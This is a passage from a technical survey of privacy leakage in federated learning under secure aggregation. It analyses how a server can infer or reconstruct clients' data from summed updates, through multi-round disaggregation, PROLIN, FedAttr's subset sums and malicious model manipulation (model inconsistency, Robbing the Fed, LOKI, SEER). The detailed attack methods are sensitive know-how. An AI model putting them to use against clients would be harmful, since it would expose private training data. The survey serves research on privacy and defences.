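In each entry of the sum, the other clients' noise is much larger than a single client's value. But a server choosing between two candidates for that client's update can combine the weak evidence from all d entries. Each entry has a squared signal-to-noise ratio of about 2/N, so together they give about 2d/N.

Ngo and colleagues prove a related result for the worst case, where the candidates can be any two updates up to a given length. The pair that is easiest to tell apart has a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 2√(d/N), so s² is at least 4d/N. This bound on s² is twice the value for a typical pair because the two updates point in opposite directions. Hiding a client in this worst case would take many more clients than weights, and in practice there are usually far fewer. Splitting the model into chunks and aggregating each one separately doesn't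 help, because the evidence from the chunks adds up in the same way.

### One case, three measures

Suppose N = 1,000 clients each send an update with d = 1,000,000 entries, and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The updates vary in every direction, so d* = d.

An update has a length of about √d = 1,000, and the sum has a length of about √(Nd) = 31,600. Their inner product is about d, since the other clients' contributions average out to zero. The cosine similarity between the update and the sum is therefore

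$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{Nd}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N} \approx 0.03 .$$

By the formula of Elkordy and colleagues, which is exact for bell curves, the mutual information is

$$\frac{d}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1} \approx \frac{d}{2N} = 500 \text{ nats},$$

or about 720 bits. The squared signal-to-noise ratio between two typical candidates is 2d/N = 2,000, so s is about 45. The server picks the wrong candidate about once in $10^{110}$ attempts.

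The three numbers describe the same sum. The cosine of 0.03 is well above what an unrelated update would give, which is about 0, give or take 0.001. The 720 bits are only 1.6% of a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 photos, by the estimate above, but they are enough to pick the client's update out of a list of a trillion with practically no risk of error. For normal distributions, s² between typical candidates is about four times the mutual information in nats, so Elkordy and colleagues' bound and Ngo and colleagues' attack are consistent with each other. The leak shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but it starts from a number about as large as the model's parameter count.

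The result depends heavily on how many directions the gradients vary in. With 1,000 clients and equal variation in each of d* directions:

| Directions d* | Average cosine with the sum | Mutual information (nats) | s² between two candidates | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 5 | 20 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 500 | 2,000 | practically all |

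The cosine is the same in every row because it depends only on the number of clients, so it doesn't distinguish a sum that hides a client fairly well from one that exposes it. In the bottom row, it would take about two million clients to bring s down to 1. Sums hide clients well when each update contains few numbers. If 10,000 clients sum their updates to a model of 100 weights, the server guesses right about 53% of the time.

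### Does the attacker know too much?

The obvious objection to the audit is that no real server has two complete updates and knows that the client sent one of them. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) gives the usual defence of secure aggregation, which is that someone who learns confidential information from the sum is unlikely to be able to tell which client it came from without background knowledge. It also acknowledges that secure aggregation gives a strictly weaker guarantee than differential privacy.

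Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, argue for a more realistic attacker, who can't tamper with the training data and wants to know whether a typical record was in it. They suggest that this attacker fits hospitals and banks, where few people can insert records. They proved that averaging gradients over several examples gives some protection without added noise. When they fine-tuned 650 weights of a model on CIFAR-10, it met their privacy definition without added noise at μ = 0.86. At that level, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate can detect about 7% of the training records.

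However, the protection against this weaker attacker depends on the same ratio. Leemann and colleagues find that μ grows like √(d/n), so we can infer little about a model with millions of weights from the result for 650. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, reach the same conclusion for an attacker who has one candidate and knows the population's mean and covariance. They show that a record leaks in proportion to its squared distance from the population mean, measured relative to the covariance and divided by n, so unusual records leak more than average. The average over all records is d/n, half the value for two candidates, so in the worked case s² falls from 2,000 to 1,000.

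The attack is also older than federated learning. Azize and Basu trace it to 2008 work that detected individuals in published averages of genomic datasets, which have many columns and relatively few people.

**Imperfect candidates.** The server usually can't calculate a client's exact update, especially under FedAvg. Azize and Basu proved that using the wrong candidate multiplies s by the cosine of the angle between the wrong candidate and the right one, measured after whitening. In the worked case, s is about 32 for the right candidate. A candidate with a cosine of only 0.1 still gives an s of 3.2, and the attacker is right 94% of the time.

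A server can test for one record without guessing the rest of the client's data. If each of the 1,000 clients averages the gradients of 32 examples, the sum covers 32,000 examples. If those gradients are independent and vary equally in all directions, s² for one record is 1,000,000/32,000, or about 31, and the server can tell with 99.7% accuracy whether the record took part.

The covariance matrix of updates to a million weights has $10^{12}$ entries, and estimating them all takes at least a million simulated updates. Leemann and colleagues found that their attack matched the theory when they knew the gradient distribution, and became weaker when they had to estimate it.

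A server that ignores the covariance can take the inner product of the sum with the difference between the candidates. This works as well as the best test if all directions have equal variance, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose 100 of the million directions have a variance of 10,000 and the rest have a variance of 1. Noise from the 100 high-variance directions then lowers s² from 2,000 to about 0.8, which gives 67% correct guesses. The server can fix this without the whole covariance matrix. With about 10,000 simulated updates, it could locate the high-variance directions well enough to leave them out, which brings s² back to around 1,000.

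Real gradients may not follow a bell curve. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) tests this only along single directions, because 4,000 samples are too few to test it directly in about 10,000 dimensions. Elkordy and colleagues' bound is valid only if their assumptions hold. But Ngo and colleagues use the bell curve only to design their attack and get their error rates by counting errors, so a poor fit would have made the attack look weaker.

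A sum of updates stays the same if two clients swap theirs, so the server can learn from it that a record was in the round but not which client held it. This protection matters a great deal for a photo on one of a thousand phones. It matters much less if taking part is itself the secret, as in a model for patients with one disease, or if only one hospital in the group could have treated the patient.

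Some practitioners already test for this kind of leak. In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), institutions use secure aggregation to find patterns shared across donors' immune cells. The paper acknowledges that secure aggregation doesn't limit what the result reveals about a donor, and tests for this leak with a membership attack. The attacker measures how closely a person's profile fits the published patterns, which tend to fit the donors who shaped them better than other people. The attack needs neither a second candidate nor a covariance matrix.

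### When the sum alone gives differential privacy

Differential privacy has to hold for any data, and Elkordy and colleagues give an example in which the sum does not provide it. Three clients' updates are zero in the last quarter of their entries, and the fourth client's update is not. The sum then shows the fourth client's values there without any noise, so no finite ε bounds the leak. They expect this to be very rare in practice when clients have similar data. But in a language model with one input per word, it happens whenever only one client types a particular word.

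Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, worked out when the sum can satisfy differential privacy without added noise. They asked whether the server could notice that a client had replaced one record. The server may know all the other data, so the only randomness left is in which records the clients sample for their batches.

They proved that the replacement record's gradient must lie in the span of the other gradients, meaning that some weighted combination of them equals it. Suppose all the other gradients are multiples of (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0). The third entry of their sum is then always 0. If the new record's gradient is (0, 0, 1), a non-zero third entry proves that the record was included. The server sees a non-zero entry whenever the client samples the record, so δ must be at least the probability of sampling it. For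 a client that samples 32 of its 1,000 records, this is 3.2%, far too high for a δ.

Lying in the span is not enough. With ordinary batches, the sum can take only finitely many values, one for each possible choice of records, and a new record generally produces values that were impossible before. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider clients that give every record a random weight drawn from a bell curve. The sum then follows a bell curve too, and they proved a finite ε if its covariance is non-singular, which means that the noise reaches every direction. If each client has D records and clips each gradient to length C, then for any α > 1 that keeps the denominator positive,

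$$\varepsilon \le \Big(\frac{2\alpha B C^2}{D^2} + \frac{\alpha C^2}{(\alpha-1)D}\Big)\,\frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i - \alpha C^2/D} \;+\; \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1} .$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of client i's gradients in the direction where they vary least. Adding clients increases the sum of these values, which reduces ε. But the guarantee depends on the direction of least variance, while mutual information sums the leakage over all directions.

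Large models fail this condition. A client with 1,000 records has 1,000 gradients, which span at most 1,000 directions. In a model with a million weights, the client's gradients don't vary in at least 999,000 directions, so $\lambda_i$ is 0 and the bound gives no guarantee.

Even if gradients varied equally in every direction, the clients would need a lot of data. Clipping limits the total variance to C², so each $\lambda_i$ would be at most C²/d, and the denominator would be positive only if the clients together had more records than the model has weights. For ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻⁵, B = 32 and D = 1,000, they would need about twelve times as many records as weights.

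Zhang and colleagues also prove a version for gradients that lie in the same smaller subspace, where the noise only has to cover that subspace. This condition is more plausible, because the gradients of large networks tend to concentrate in relatively few directions during training. It also explains why Elkordy and colleagues could get a finite bound from a singular covariance. They assume that the client's data comes from the same distribution as everyone else's, so the client's gradient stays within the directions in which the others vary.

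Nobody can check this assumption without seeing the clients' individual gradients, which secure aggregation hides. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that clients need to add their own noise. Mehmood and colleagues describe this as each client contributing a share of the total noise.

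## Recovering one client's update from several sums

A sum hides a client's update less well when the server can compare it with other sums. Over a training run, the server collects hundreds of sums from a changing group of clients. In the three-client example, the clients held 13, 5 and 17, and the server learned only the total, 35. Suppose client 3 misses the next round and the other two send the same numbers again. The new total is 18, so the server can subtract it from 35 to get client 3's number, 17. This leak occurs even though the clients used fresh masks and the protocol worked correctly in both rounds.

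So, Güler and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, point out that proofs for single rounds don't cover such comparisons. If A is the group that takes part in both rounds and client i takes part only in the first, the difference between the two sums is

$$\sum_{j \in A \cup \{i\}} x_j^{(1)} - \sum_{j \in A} x_j^{(2)} = x_i^{(1)} + \sum_{j \in A} \big(x_j^{(1)} - x_j^{(2)}\big) .$$

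The last term is the drift, the total change in the other clients' updates between the rounds. If clients 1 and 2 send 14 and 5 in the second round instead of 13 and 5, the server gets 16 instead of 17.

### From two sums to many

Two groups rarely differ by exactly one client, but the server can combine more than two rounds. Suppose a federation has N clients in total, of whom some take part in each of n rounds. Write P for the participation matrix, which has a 1 in row t and column j if client j took part in round t and a 0 otherwise. Put the clients' updates in the rows of a matrix X and the sums in the rows of a matrix S. If the updates don't change between rounds, then

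$$S = P\,X .$$

This is a system of linear equations, repeated for each of the d entries of the update. The server can isolate client i if it can find weights, one per round, that make the weighted rows of P sum to 1 in column i and 0 in every other column. In the example above, the weights are 1 and −1. Sami and Güler solved a system of the same kind, whose equations came from the positions of sparse updates.

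The server needs at least N rounds to isolate the updates of all N clients. So and colleagues proved that when participants are selected at random, N rounds are enough, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as N grows. Their proof assumes that the clients selected and the clients left out are each a fixed share of the federation, and that each client's update is the same in every round.

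### Working out who took part

The server needs to know P to solve these equations, and it normally does, because it selects the participants and, in the 2017 protocol, lists the clients whose messages arrived. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who doesn't know P can reconstruct it from the sums and some routine usage statistics, such as how often each device trained. Google's system recorded this so that engineers could check that training wasn't draining batteries.

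Tracking one entry of the sum across rounds gives a list of n numbers. This list is a weighted combination of the clients' attendance records, where each client's weight is its value for that entry. Every entry gives another combination of the same records. A model has far more entries than the federation has clients, so the lists together span the same space as the records. The attacker then searches that space for lists of zeros and ones, the form an attendance record takes.

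Many such lists may exist, and finding them takes exponential time in the worst case. Without usage statistics, an earlier method could handle only about 30 rounds. Usage statistics, such as a client having trained three times in rounds 1 to 5 and twice in rounds 6 to 10, rule out most candidates, and a standard solver can then find the right list for each client. The attacker uses P to estimate the updates by least squares, which picks the values that fit all the sums most closely.

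Lam and colleagues simulated training in which a tenth of the clients took part in each round and the attacker knew how many times each client took part in every ten rounds. They reconstructed the attendance of 1,024 clients perfectly from 2,048 rounds, but recovered none of it from 1,024 rounds. Missing counts mattered less when there were more rounds. For 128 clients with nine tenths of the counts missing, they recovered 3% of the attendance records from 256 rounds and 99% from 1,024.

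Separating the updates makes the older attacks work again. In one test, each client held a single small photo, and the attacker ran gradient matching on a simple fully connected network. The reconstruction closest to an original had a PSNR of 36.5 for one client's update, 18.8 for the sum of two and 6.1 for the sum of 32. Disaggregation let the attacker work from one client's update again. With FedAvg updates from four passes over 64 photos, the closest reconstruction scored 13.3 from a sum of ten clients and 18.6 from an update disaggregated out of a federation of 100. The closest reconstruction from a single client's update in one round scored 16.0, lower than from the disaggregated update, probably because disaggregation estimates a client's average update over many rounds, which smooths out the randomness of individual rounds.

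### Why updates drift

Real updates drift because the model changes, because clients draw different batches and because their data changes over time.

A server can remove the first cause by freezing the model, as in Sami and Güler's attack. Lam and colleagues froze it in their main experiments, where 100 clients trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds. They recovered the whole participation matrix in nearly all settings. Most exceptions were settings where clients trained on a random 90% of their photos each time.

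They then let the model train normally, as it would under an honest-but-curious server, with a learning rate of 0.001. The outcome depended almost entirely on the number of steps each client took before sending its update:

| Local steps per round | Share of the participation matrix recovered |
|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | 100% |
| 32 | 30% to 52% |
| 64 or more | 0% |

Different combinations of batch size, dataset size and passes gave nearly the same result when the number of local steps was the same. With a learning rate ten times higher, the attack usually failed even after few local steps. The attack is therefore easiest when the model is close to convergence and hardest early in training, when the model changes quickly, whereas gradient matching works best early in training.

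These failures concern the attendance records, which a server usually has anyway. For a server that knows P, drift adds error to the estimated updates. Suppose each client's update varies independently around its own average, with standard deviation σ in each entry, and a share q of the clients takes part in each round. If n is larger than N, the typical error of the least-squares estimate of a client's average is about

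$$\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{(1-q)(n-N)}} .$$

With 50 clients, 20% participation and 300 rounds, the error is half of σ, so the server can estimate a client's average update more precisely than it could by intercepting one of that client's messages. With 200 clients and 300 rounds, the error is about 1.6σ. Real estimates are worse because all the clients' updates also shift slowly together as the model trains, which the formula leaves out.

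### Keeping clients in fixed groups

So and colleagues prevent the leak by restricting which clients may take part together. Their method, Multi-RoundSecAgg, divides the clients into groups of T, and in any round either all the members of a group take part or none do. With eight clients in pairs and four clients per round, the server may choose any two of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, which gives six possible rounds. Clients 1 and 2 always take part in the same rounds, so no weighting of the rounds can separate their updates, and the server can isolate at most their sum.

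This holds for any number of rounds, even if the updates never change. So and colleagues also proved that their guarantee can't be met without such groups. They rejected a weaker requirement, that every combination of the sums should involve at least T clients, because a combination such as $100x_1 + x_2$ would satisfy it for T = 2 while revealing $x_1$ almost exactly.

The price is participation, since one missing member keeps the whole group out. So and colleagues tested 120 clients with 12 places per round. If each client is unavailable 30% of the time, their formula gives:

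| Group size T | Possible sets of participants | Rounds that can go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random selection) | about 10¹⁶ | practically all |
| 3 | about 91,000 | practically all |
| 4 | 4,060 | 99% |
| 6 | 190 | 70% |
| 12 | 10 | 13% |

In training on CIFAR-10 with photos spread evenly across the clients, groups of three, four and six reached about the same accuracy as random selection, while groups of twelve had the lowest accuracy.

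The guarantee is modest, though. A server that can isolate the sum of three clients has far fewer updates to separate than if it saw only the sum of all twelve in the round, and sums of a few clients hide little when updates vary in many directions. If two members of a group of three collude with the server, the third has no protection. The method also requires the server to respect the groups and every client to stay connected throughout the round. If a client drops out after the server has chosen its group, the sum of the remaining clients would include only part of that group, so the server would have to abandon the round without learning the sum.

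### Looking for one property

An attacker can test whether a client has a certain record without recovering the client's whole update. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* presents PROLIN, an attack by an honest-but-curious server that knows who took part in each round and has some data similar to the clients' own. In every round, the server computes many updates on its own data, half of them from batches that contain the target record, and trains a logistic regression to tell the two kinds apart. The regression's weights form a vector $v_t$, and the score $\langle v_t, x\rangle$ tends to be higher for an update $x$ computed on data with the record.

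Because the score is linear, the server can calculate the total of the clients' scores from the sum of their updates:

$$\Big\langle v_t, \sum_j P_{tj}\, x_j^{(t)} \Big\rangle = \sum_j P_{tj}\, \big\langle v_t, x_j^{(t)} \big\rangle .$$

Each round now gives one equation, with one unknown score per client, instead of one equation for every entry of the model. PROLIN solves for the scores with a form of least squares that gives more weight to rounds in which the detector worked well and discourages extreme scores. It then searches for the set of clients with the record that best explains the scores, given how the detector's output was distributed in each round.

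PROLIN gains by matching each round's detector to that round's sum, which helps because a record leaves a clearer trace early in training, when gradients are large, than later. If the detector were the same in every round, applying it before or after least squares would give the same result, because both are linear.

The tests used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, with 50 clients, ten of them in each of 300 rounds. Five clients had the target record. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of accusations that were right with the share of guilty clients that the server found. Accusing all 50 clients would score 18%. For membership inference:

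- PROLIN peaked at 79% and 86% in two of the configurations.
- Lam and colleagues' approach, which estimates whole updates first, reached 83% in the first of these at round 20, but its score then dropped quickly. The server wouldn't know at which round to stop.
- Larger local datasets lowered every method's score, since one record among many changes the update less.

Across all tests, including those with clients that sabotaged the training, PROLIN's lowest score was 69% and the older approach's was 56%. PROLIN took about 100 rounds to settle, twice the number of clients.

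The older approach did better in one sabotage test, where clients trained their models to make more errors instead of fewer. It found the saboteurs with an F1 score of 100%, against 76% for PROLIN. With the same 300 rounds, the older approach's score fell to 69% when the federation grew to 100 clients and to 21% at 200. The error formula above predicts such a drop, because the equations barely outnumber the unknowns.

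A server can legitimately recover individual updates from several sums to catch saboteurs, whom secure aggregation normally hides, but the same method lets it spy on honest clients.

The experimental conditions favoured the attack. The models were small, the clients' data came from the same distribution as the server's, and some clients had as few as 25 images. Each client also trained on all its data in every round, so the target record always influenced its client's update.

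### Several sums in one round

Attacks that combine sums from different rounds have to account for changes in each client's update between rounds. If the server obtains several sums over different groups of clients in the same round, each client's update is the same in every sum that includes it, so the equations relating the sums to the updates are exact.

Some federations produce such sums by design. When devices differ in computing power, weaker ones may train only part of the model, so the entries of a single round's total cover different groups of clients. *Breaking Privacy in Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) describes two attacks on these schemes by a malicious server, one for when clients keep training the same part and one for when the parts change every round. Despite secure aggregation, the attacks reconstructed images from a target group almost perfectly, for batches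 of up to 20.

*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) creates several sums per round on purpose. It is designed for institutions that jointly fine-tune a language model, some of which have trained on documents whose licence doesn't allow it. The documents' owner has hidden a watermark in them, a statistical pattern that a model picks up when it trains on the text. Testing the finished model shows that somebody used the documents. FedAttr is meant to show which institutions did, while keeping the privacy of secure aggregation.

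To examine client i, the server draws M random subsets $U_1, \dots, U_M$ that contain client i and k others, and M random subsets $V_1, \dots, V_M$ of k clients without client i. It asks for the sum S(W) of the updates over each subset W and computes

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(U_m) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(V_m) = x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \alpha_j\, x_j .$$

The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is the share of the U subsets that contain client j minus the share of the V subsets that do. If client 4 is in three of five U subsets and two of five V subsets, its coefficient is 0.2. The other clients' coefficients average zero over the random draws, so the estimate is right on average, and their updates act as a mask of random size. Zhang and colleagues measure the size of this mask by the masking strength, $c = \sum_{j\ne i} \alpha_j^2$, and make the server redraw the subsets if c is too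 small.

The server sends the estimate to the owner of the documents, who has the watermark detection key. The owner adds the estimate to the current global model, tests the result for the watermark, and subtracts the score of the global model alone. Without this subtraction, clean clients would also score high, because the global model has already absorbed the watermark from earlier rounds. The owner sums the differences over T rounds, divides by √T, and accuses the client if the result is above 4.

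### How well FedAttr identifies clients

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, with ten clients for five rounds. The clients trained only 24.1 million weights added to the model. Each client had about 20,800 conversations, and three of them had watermarks in a fifth of their training data. By default, k and M were both 5, so the server requested 100 sums per round, 50 over six clients and 50 over five.

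FedAttr identified every client that had used watermarked text and accused none of the others. This held for two kinds of watermark and two ways of combining the updates, with three runs of each combination. That gives only nine guilty and 21 clean clients per combination, too few to show that false accusations are rare. The scores are more convincing than the counts, since guilty clients averaged 14.1 and clean ones 0.6 in one setting.

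FedAttr worked less well when Zhang and colleagues divided the conversations very unequally. It found only 67% of the guilty clients after five rounds, but all of them after ten. In the most uneven split, it also wrongly flagged 11% of the clean clients.

The FedAttr paper also applied the watermark test directly to each client's true update, and the test wrongly flagged 57% to 71% of the clean clients. Unlike FedAttr, this version didn't subtract the global model's score, so the comparison shows the value of the subtraction but gives little evidence of how much accuracy FedAttr loses by working from sums.

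### Testing the privacy claim

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the mutual information between a client's update and its estimate, under assumptions like those of Elkordy and colleagues:

$$I(x_i; \hat{x}_i) \;\le\; \frac{d^*}{2}\log\Big(1+\frac{1}{c_{\min}}\Big) + \frac{C\,d^*}{c_{\min}} .$$

Here $d^*$ is the number of directions in which updates vary, $C$ is an unknown constant, and $c_{\min}$ is the smallest masking strength the server accepts. They summarise the bound as shrinking in proportion to $d^*/k$, but the default settings give $c_{\min} = 0.444$, which makes the first term about 0.59 nats for each direction. The same kind of formula gives about 0.05 for an ordinary sum of ten clients. The second term is worse, because dividing by 0.444 more than doubles $C$.

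Larger subsets don't help a federation of ten. The masking strength averages

$$\frac{2k}{M}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{N-1}\Big),$$

and with M = 5 this peaks at 0.889, when k is 4 or 5. Beyond that the U and V subsets overlap so much that the other clients cancel out.

A cosine shows how thin the mask is. Take away the part of the updates that all clients share, and suppose that what remains is equally long for every client and nearly perpendicular between clients. The squared length of the estimate is then 1 + c times that of the true update, so the cosine between the two is

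$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.889}} \approx 0.73 .$$

For an ordinary sum of ten clients' updates, the figure would be 0.32. The part that all the updates share doesn't add error to the estimate either. The other clients' coefficients add up to zero, so the estimate contains the shared part once, as the target client's update does.

If updates varied in only 20 directions and followed a normal distribution, an attacker choosing between two candidate updates would choose correctly 85% of the time from the ordinary sum and 99.96% of the time from the FedAttr estimate.

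Better detection also means a thinner mask. The table combines the scores that Zhang and colleagues measured for one kind of watermark with cosines from the formula above:

| Subsets of each kind, M | Cosine with the true update | Average score, guilty clients | Average score, clean clients | Clean clients accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 12.4 | 3.9 | 0% |
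| 5 | 0.73 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 14.9 | 0.1 | 0% |

### What the server can solve for

The bound applies to a single estimate, but the server computes the estimates from the sums, and it has all 100 sums in every round. Zhang and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server, which may try to infer what it can from those sums, but they don't analyse the sums jointly. The derivation below is original to this report and uses only the protocol's published settings.

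Number the subsets from 1 to 100, and let $P_{qj}$ be 1 if subset q contains client j and 0 otherwise. The server knows every $P_{qj}$, because it drew the subsets. For each entry of the update it has

$$S(W_q) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} P_{qj}\, x_j , \qquad q = 1, \dots, 100 .$$

These are 100 equations in ten unknowns. Ten independent equations determine every client's update exactly, and the sums over random subsets of five and six clients are practically certain to include ten independent ones. The server can use the other 90 equations to check the answer. Drift can't affect the result because all the sums come from the same round.

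The server can recover individual updates by subtraction, usually without solving the full system. If a six-client subset contains every client in a five-client subset, the difference between their sums is the remaining client's unmasked update. Ten clients can form 252 groups of five, and each group of six contains six of them, so a random pair of one large and one small subset matches with probability 6/252. The 50 large and 50 small subsets make 2,500 pairs, so about 60 match in a typical round, or six for each client.

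The protocol's safeguards don't prevent this. The protocol refuses to sum over fewer than five clients, but that rule applies to each sum, not to the difference between two sums. The check on masking strength applies to the coefficients in one client's estimate, and the server can combine the same sums with other coefficients. The owner can identify a guilty client only if the estimates carry information specific to that client, so the 100% detection rate is not evidence that the sums protect the clients.

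One possible repair is to change the cryptography so that the server learns only the ten estimates, not the sums behind them. However, the estimates are ten equations in the same ten updates, so anyone who has them all and knows which subsets the server drew can almost always solve for every update. The owner of the documents receives all ten estimates, so the protection would depend partly on the owner not knowing the subsets. Zhang and colleagues assume in their own bound that the attacker knows them.

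Even with the unmasked updates, the server couldn't immediately recover the clients' conversations, because each client takes about 650 local steps per round and the attacks that recover text from transformers need something close to a single gradient. Membership and property inference would still be possible, as they would be without secure aggregation. The rule from So and colleagues would stop the server from isolating one client's update, because clients in the same group would appear in exactly the same sums. The owner could then use FedAttr to identify which group had used the documents, but not which client.

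## When the server sends altered models

Even a perfect secure aggregation protocol guarantees only that the server learns nothing beyond the sum of the updates. But each client computes its update from the model the server sends, so the server influences what goes into the sum. If client i receives the model $\theta_i$, and g stands for its local training, then

$$x_i = g(\theta_i, D_i) .$$

The security proof treats $x_i$ as given. It covers a malicious server that forges protocol messages, but the model isn't one of those messages. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can use this gap to isolate one client's update. The attacks would work even if a trusted third party added up the updates.

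### Different models for different clients

In model inconsistency, the server sends different models to different clients in the same round. In the simplest version, the target receives the ordinary model and every other client receives one that produces a zero gradient on any data. ReLU makes such a model easy to build. If a neuron has zero weights and a negative bias, then z = w·u + β is negative for every input u, so the neuron outputs 0 and the gradients of its weights and bias are zero. In many networks the server needs to do this only to the first layer or to the normalisation layers.

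In the earlier three-client example, client 1's entry was 0.3, which it sent as 13 plus masks. If clients 2 and 3 receive dead models, their entries are 0, which they convert to 10. The masks cancel as usual, and the server gets 33. It subtracts the three shifts of 10 and divides by 10 to recover client 1's entry, 0.3.

The attack takes one round and works for any number of clients, whereas attacks that compare sums usually need many rounds. It also works with FedAvg, because a zero gradient leaves the weights unchanged at every local step. Other clients' values mix only into the biases of the last layer, which usually has no ReLU, and the server can ignore those biases. The server then has one client's update but still has to extract data from it, so batch size and local steps limit the extraction as they would without masks.

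The target sees nothing unusual, but the other clients can easily notice that their gradients are zero everywhere. If they all refuse to send their updates, too few clients remain for the server to unmask the target's update.

Pasquini and colleagues also designed a quieter attack, the canary gradient, which tests whether the target's batch contains a particular photo. The server picks one channel of a normalisation layer and uses that channel's scale and shift parameters. It sets both to zero in the other clients' models, so their gradients for these parameters are zero. It trains the target's model so that the channel is active only for the chosen photo. If the gradient summed across clients is non-zero for either parameter, the photo was probably in the target's batch.

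In tests on a ResNet-20 with three photo datasets, the channel always responded when the photo was present. The test was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 photos and at least 96% accurate in every setting. Its errors were false alarms caused by similar-looking photos. Two zeros among hundreds of thousands of entries are hard to notice, because gradients from unaltered models also contain many zeros. A server could instead train the channel to respond to a type of content, such as red cars.

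### One altered model for everyone

A malicious server can also attack by sending every client the same model. In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) insert a fully connected layer with staggered thresholds, which Diana and colleagues later used on tables. The layer's neurons all measure the same quantity, such as an image's brightness, and the server can recover any image whose measurement is the only one between two neighbouring thresholds. The server uses similar public images to set the thresholds so that an image is equally likely to fall between any two neighbouring ones.

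Secure aggregation doesn't interfere with this attack, because the sum looks like the gradient of one large batch. Under FedSGD, ten clients with 100 images each are equivalent to one client with 1,000. Fowl and colleagues placed 128 neurons in front of a ResNet-18 and recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photos almost perfectly.

Larger groups need more neurons if the server wants most of the images, but not if it wants only one. Suppose it makes a single gap so narrow that each of n images falls into it with probability 1/n. The probability that exactly one does is

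$$n\cdot\frac{1}{n}\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^{n-1} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\% ,$$

however large n is. Fowl and colleagues recovered one photo exactly from a gradient averaged over 16,384, with an added layer that enlarged the ResNet-18 by about 1%. The server doesn't learn whose photo it is, unless the photo itself reveals that. Secure aggregation then hides only who sent what.

Local steps are a greater obstacle, because the neurons' weights and thresholds shift as the client trains. Fowl and colleagues adapted the layer so that each neuron responds only within its own gap, but this version needs larger weights as the layer grows, and eventually the updates are so small in comparison that they are lost to rounding. In tests reported in *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), it recovered 7.6% of the images with 15 clients and under 1% with 30.

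LOKI avoids this by giving each client its own part of the update. The server places a convolutional layer in front of the fully connected one. In client k's copy, only three filters, one per colour, pass the image on, and the others output zero. The weight gradients of different clients then occupy different coordinates of the sum, so the server can tell whose image it has recovered. The bias gradients still mix, so the server can't divide by them. Instead it rescales each image so that its brightest pixel is 1, which may change the brightness but not the content.

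LOKI also multiplies the image by a large factor and shrinks the next layer's weights to match. The first image to activate a neuron then changes its weights so much that later images rarely activate it. In one round, 100 clients trained on 64 images each, making five passes in mini-batches of eight. The server recovered:

| Data | Images recovered by LOKI, of 6,400 | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
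| CIFAR-100 | 5,290 (83%) | 50 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5,202 (81%) | 49 |
| MNIST | 4,907 (77%) | 49 |

Zhao and colleagues counted an image as recovered if its SSIM was above 0.5, a looser standard than an exact copy. The recovery rate stayed high in tests with up to 500 clients. If every client gets the same model, the rate falls slightly and the server can no longer tell which client an image came from. But for 100 clients and 32 × 32 pixel colour images, the added layers have about 80 million weights, roughly three times as many as the ResNet-50 they were attached to.

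### Limits on learned manipulation

These attacks rely on hand-set weights, which leave patterns a client could look for. SEER, an attack from 2024, instead trains the shared model together with a secret decoder on the server. It can recover one image, such as the darkest, from a batch of 512, and the model's weights look natural. Fei Wang and Baochun Li argue in *Hear No Evil* (June 2025) that two ordinary features of federated learning defeat it.

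The first is modern normalisation. Batch normalisation uses statistics of the whole batch, which lets the network compare images and single out the darkest. SEER uses this to isolate one image more than 90% of the time. Layer and group normalisation, common in newer networks, treat each image separately, so the network can only apply a fixed threshold, which isolates one image at most about 37% of the time.

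The other is local training. The client minimises its own loss, which is unrelated to the secret decoder, so several training steps overwrite the server's settings. Wang and Li cite SEER's results, in which the attack weakened considerably after five rounds of FedSGD.

Wang and Li's conclusion that altered models aren't a serious threat in practice is stronger than this evidence supports. Their experiments cover only ways of detecting altered models, and they didn't test SEER with layer normalisation or several local steps. At a 37% chance per batch, an attack would still expose an image about every third attempt. The argument about local steps also doesn't apply to hand-set attacks such as LOKI, which they dismiss because clients could detect them.

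*From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer hand-set attack that works with both layer normalisation and local steps. It targets the fine-tuning of language models, in which clients usually freeze the main model and train small added modules called adapters. The server alters one adapter so that each training text activates its own neuron and no neuron changes more than once during local training. If a neuron changed more than once, the usual optimisers, Adam and AdamW, would mix the texts together because they carry information over from earlier steps.

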